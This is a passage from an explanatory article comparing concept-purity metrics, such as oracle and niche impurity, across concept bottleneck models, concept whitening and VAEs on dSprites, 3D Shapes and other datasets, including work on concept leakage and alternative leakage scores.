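| Niche impurity (lower is better) | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| MIG (higher is better) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| SAP (higher is better) | 48.7% | 48.8% |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The older scores hardly changed, but for MIG this was because the researchers estimated mutual information with a histogram of 20 bins. If the bins divide the range from 0 to 1 equally, each is 0.05 wide, so all 16 slots fall into the same bin. A finer histogram would have revealed the hidden information.

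The oracle score also missed much of the impurity. Every unit in the impure code determines all five concepts, so a perfect predictor could recover any concept from any unit with an AUC of 1. With the stated correlations, the true labels predict one another with an AUC of about 0.58, so the ideal score is about 75%, while the measured score was 22.6%. The small helper networks evidently recovered only part of the information in the units. A low oracle score is therefore weak evidence that a unit is pure.

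### The ranking

The main comparison used dSprites, with five yes-or-no concepts such as "in the left half", and 3D Shapes, with six. Each dataset had one version in which the underlying factors were independent and another in which the value of one factor restricted the possible values of the next. Each model had five training runs with different random seeds.

| Method | Information used in training | Oracle impurity | Niche impurity |
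|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | Concept and task labels | Lowest | Lowest |
| Concept whitening | Concept examples and task labels | As high as unsupervised methods, or higher | Lower than the VAEs |
| Concept discovery | Task labels | Lower than self-explaining networks | Lower than self-explaining networks |
| Self-explaining network | Task labels | Higher than some VAEs | Higher than concept discovery |
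| VAE and β-VAE | Images only | Sometimes lower than weakly supervised VAEs | Higher than weakly supervised VAEs |
| Weakly supervised VAEs | Pairs of images with a shared factor | Sometimes higher than unsupervised VAEs | Lower than unsupervised VAEs |

Concept discovery here means a method that finds concepts with the help of task labels and encourages similar examples to have similar concepts.

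The ranking was the same whether the concepts were independent or dependent. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that the scores are robust to correlation and that supervision alone may not produce pure concepts.

The poor result for self-explaining networks is unsurprising because their training loss does little to prevent a single unit from mixing concepts. VAE training does slightly favor particular axes of the latent space.

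The weakly supervised VAEs' advantage on the niche score is less impressive because their codes as a whole predicted the concepts less well than those of unsupervised VAEs. The codes held less information about the concepts, so there was less of it to find in the wrong units.

### Was the test fair to concept whitening?

The comparison used Chen and colleagues' own patch-based average to reduce each whitened axis's activation map to a single number. Keeping the whole map made the axes less pure, so the ranking reflects the better of the two versions of concept whitening.

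Averaging over a map discards much of the information about where something is, and two of the five dSprites concepts are horizontal and vertical position. A whitened axis could score badly on these because the averaging removed information about its own concept, and the oracle score also counts that loss as impurity. This can't explain the result on 3D Shapes, which has no position concepts.

The networks also differed in depth. The concept bottleneck model had four convolutional layers and three fully connected layers before its concepts, while the whitened layer was the fourth convolutional layer. A deeper whitened layer might have scored better. In a separate experiment with concept bottleneck models, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that a smaller concept encoder led to higher impurity, and Chen and colleagues' axes matched their concepts much better in late layers than in early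 ones.

For the unsupervised methods, the researchers used the true labels to match each concept with a unit that predicted it well. Whitening assigns each axis a concept in advance, so an axis that had learned the wrong concept could not be rematched. The ranking is good evidence that whitening does not guarantee purity, but weaker evidence that whitening is worse than a VAE.

This is consistent with the high concept AUCs that Chen and colleagues reported, because those correspond only to the diagonal of the purity matrix. With five concepts, 20 of the 25 entries are off the diagonal.

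Chen and colleagues also use "pure" differently. They call a unit of an ordinary network impure if information about its concept is scattered over other units, whereas the oracle score measures whether the unit carries information about other concepts. Each of their images was a crop of one labelled object, while a dSprites image has a value for all five concepts.

### Why the bottleneck model won

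The concept bottleneck model had an advantage in these tests because it trained directly on the labels that the scores use. The true concepts also determined the answer completely, so storing anything else in the model's units would have done little to improve its predictions.

Real concept lists are often incomplete. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model's value for tumour grade may encode that information too. This hidden information is called *leakage*. When the researchers removed concepts from five datasets, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons.

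Leakage matters when someone corrects a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two bottleneck models with similar accuracy on dSprites. One limited its concept values to between 0 and 1, and the other left them unrestricted. Replacing predicted concepts with the true ones raised the first model's accuracy but lowered the second's. The second had higher impurity on both scores, so its final layers probably relied on information that the corrections removed.

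### Do the impurity scores measure leakage?

Parisini and colleagues tested the scores on "hard" bottleneck models, which train their two halves separately and pass on only yes-or-no values, ruling out leakage through decimal values. Their oracle scores were still above zero on every dataset and similar to those of models with substantial leakage. Mistaken concept predictions may partly explain this, since the oracle score counts missing information. The niche score was high for hard models and tended to fall as leakage rose, so it may be unsuitable for measuring leakage.

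They propose a score based on the answer itself. It is the share of the information about the answer that a unit contains, minus the share that the true concept contains. If the unit contains 50% and the concept 20%, the leakage is 0.3. The table shows how strongly this score and the oracle score each correlated with the accuracy that bottleneck models lost to leakage when all their concepts were corrected.

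| Dataset | Leakage score | Oracle impurity score |
|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes, independent concepts | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| dSprites, independent concepts | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Bird photographs | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | −0.06 |

The oracle score did reasonably well on the two datasets used for the main ranking, so these results do not overturn that ranking. But they suggest that a similar ranking on photographs would be hard to trust.

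The oracle score also depends on the number of concepts. If k concepts are independent, the matrix for units of pure noise differs from the matrix for the true labels only on the diagonal, which gives a score of 1/√k. That is 0.45 for five concepts but 0.09 for 112, the number commonly used for the bird photographs.

In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained bottleneck models to recognise the three playing cards in an image. Models that had seen all 52 cards in many combinations identified them with 99.9% accuracy but had oracle scores of 0.19 to 0.21. Pure noise would score about 0.14 if the cards were independent. This puzzling result may arise because, with 52 concepts, nearly all the entries in the score's matrix are off the diagonal, so small errors in estimating them can outweigh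 everything else.

Furby and colleagues got a more useful result from a version with only 11 cards in six fixed hands. The score rose to 0.26, and the unit for the four of clubs could predict the six and nine of diamonds, although the four of clubs never appeared in a hand with them. When cards always appeared together, the models often looked at the wrong part of the image.

*Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025) attributes its own model's inflated oracle score to correlated concepts, arguing that the score assumes independence. The formula does not assume independence, but correlation could still change the scores even if the ranking stays the same. Researchers still use both impurity scores, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

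### Other comparisons

An earlier study, *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021), compared bottleneck models with weakly supervised VAEs on dSprites and 3D Shapes. Both needed labels for almost 40% of the training images to predict the concepts with more than 60% accuracy on average, though bottleneck models made better use of the labels. The VAEs also favoured "loud" concepts, which change many pixels. When the positions in dSprites were ten steps apart instead of one, the VAEs learned the other concepts much less well, while bottleneck models were far less affected. The study does not show whether each concept had its own unit in the VAEs, because a separate classifier predicted each concept from the whole code.

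In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared a bottleneck model trained on human concept labels with four models that got their concepts from vision-language models, which relate images to text. Their oracle score uses a different formula, so the values are not comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Oracle impurity, human labels | Oracle impurity, machine labels | DCI disentanglement, human labels | DCI disentanglement, machine labels |
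|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 0.08 | 0.15–0.16 | 0.99 | 0.20–0.28 |
| CelebA | 0.13 | 0.16–0.20 | 0.74 | 0.21–0.39 |
| Bird photographs | 0.09 | 0.10–0.16 | 0.75 | 0.18–0.60 |

On CelebA, the models with machine labels predicted the answer at least as well as the one with human labels, although their concepts were worse. On the bird photographs, the best model with machine labels used labels that closely matched the human ones. Accurate concept labels therefore seem to matter a great deal for purity, though whitening shows that supervision is not always enough.

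Some newer designs combine concept labels with a VAE. GlanceNets match some of the VAE's coordinates to labelled concepts, while *CoLiDR* (2024) first learns factors without labels and then combines them into concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists ten bottleneck designs, including these two. It reports that none deals with all six of the weaknesses it covers, such as leakage and sensitivity to small changes in the input. The list shows which problems each design addresses but doesn't compare the designs' performance in a common test.

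### Why additive models are missing

Neural additive models do not appear in these comparisons because they have no learned concept units to score. Each sub-network receives one named feature, so its output cannot contain more information about the other features than that feature does. If the features counted as the units, the two matrices would be identical and the oracle score would be zero, apart from estimation error.

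That zero would not show whether the curves are right, since the model can still attribute one feature's effect to another feature correlated with it. It would also depend on the inputs carrying no hidden information. If someone fed a bottleneck model's concept values into a neural additive model, the values could carry extra information in their decimals, and a sufficiently jagged curve could use it.
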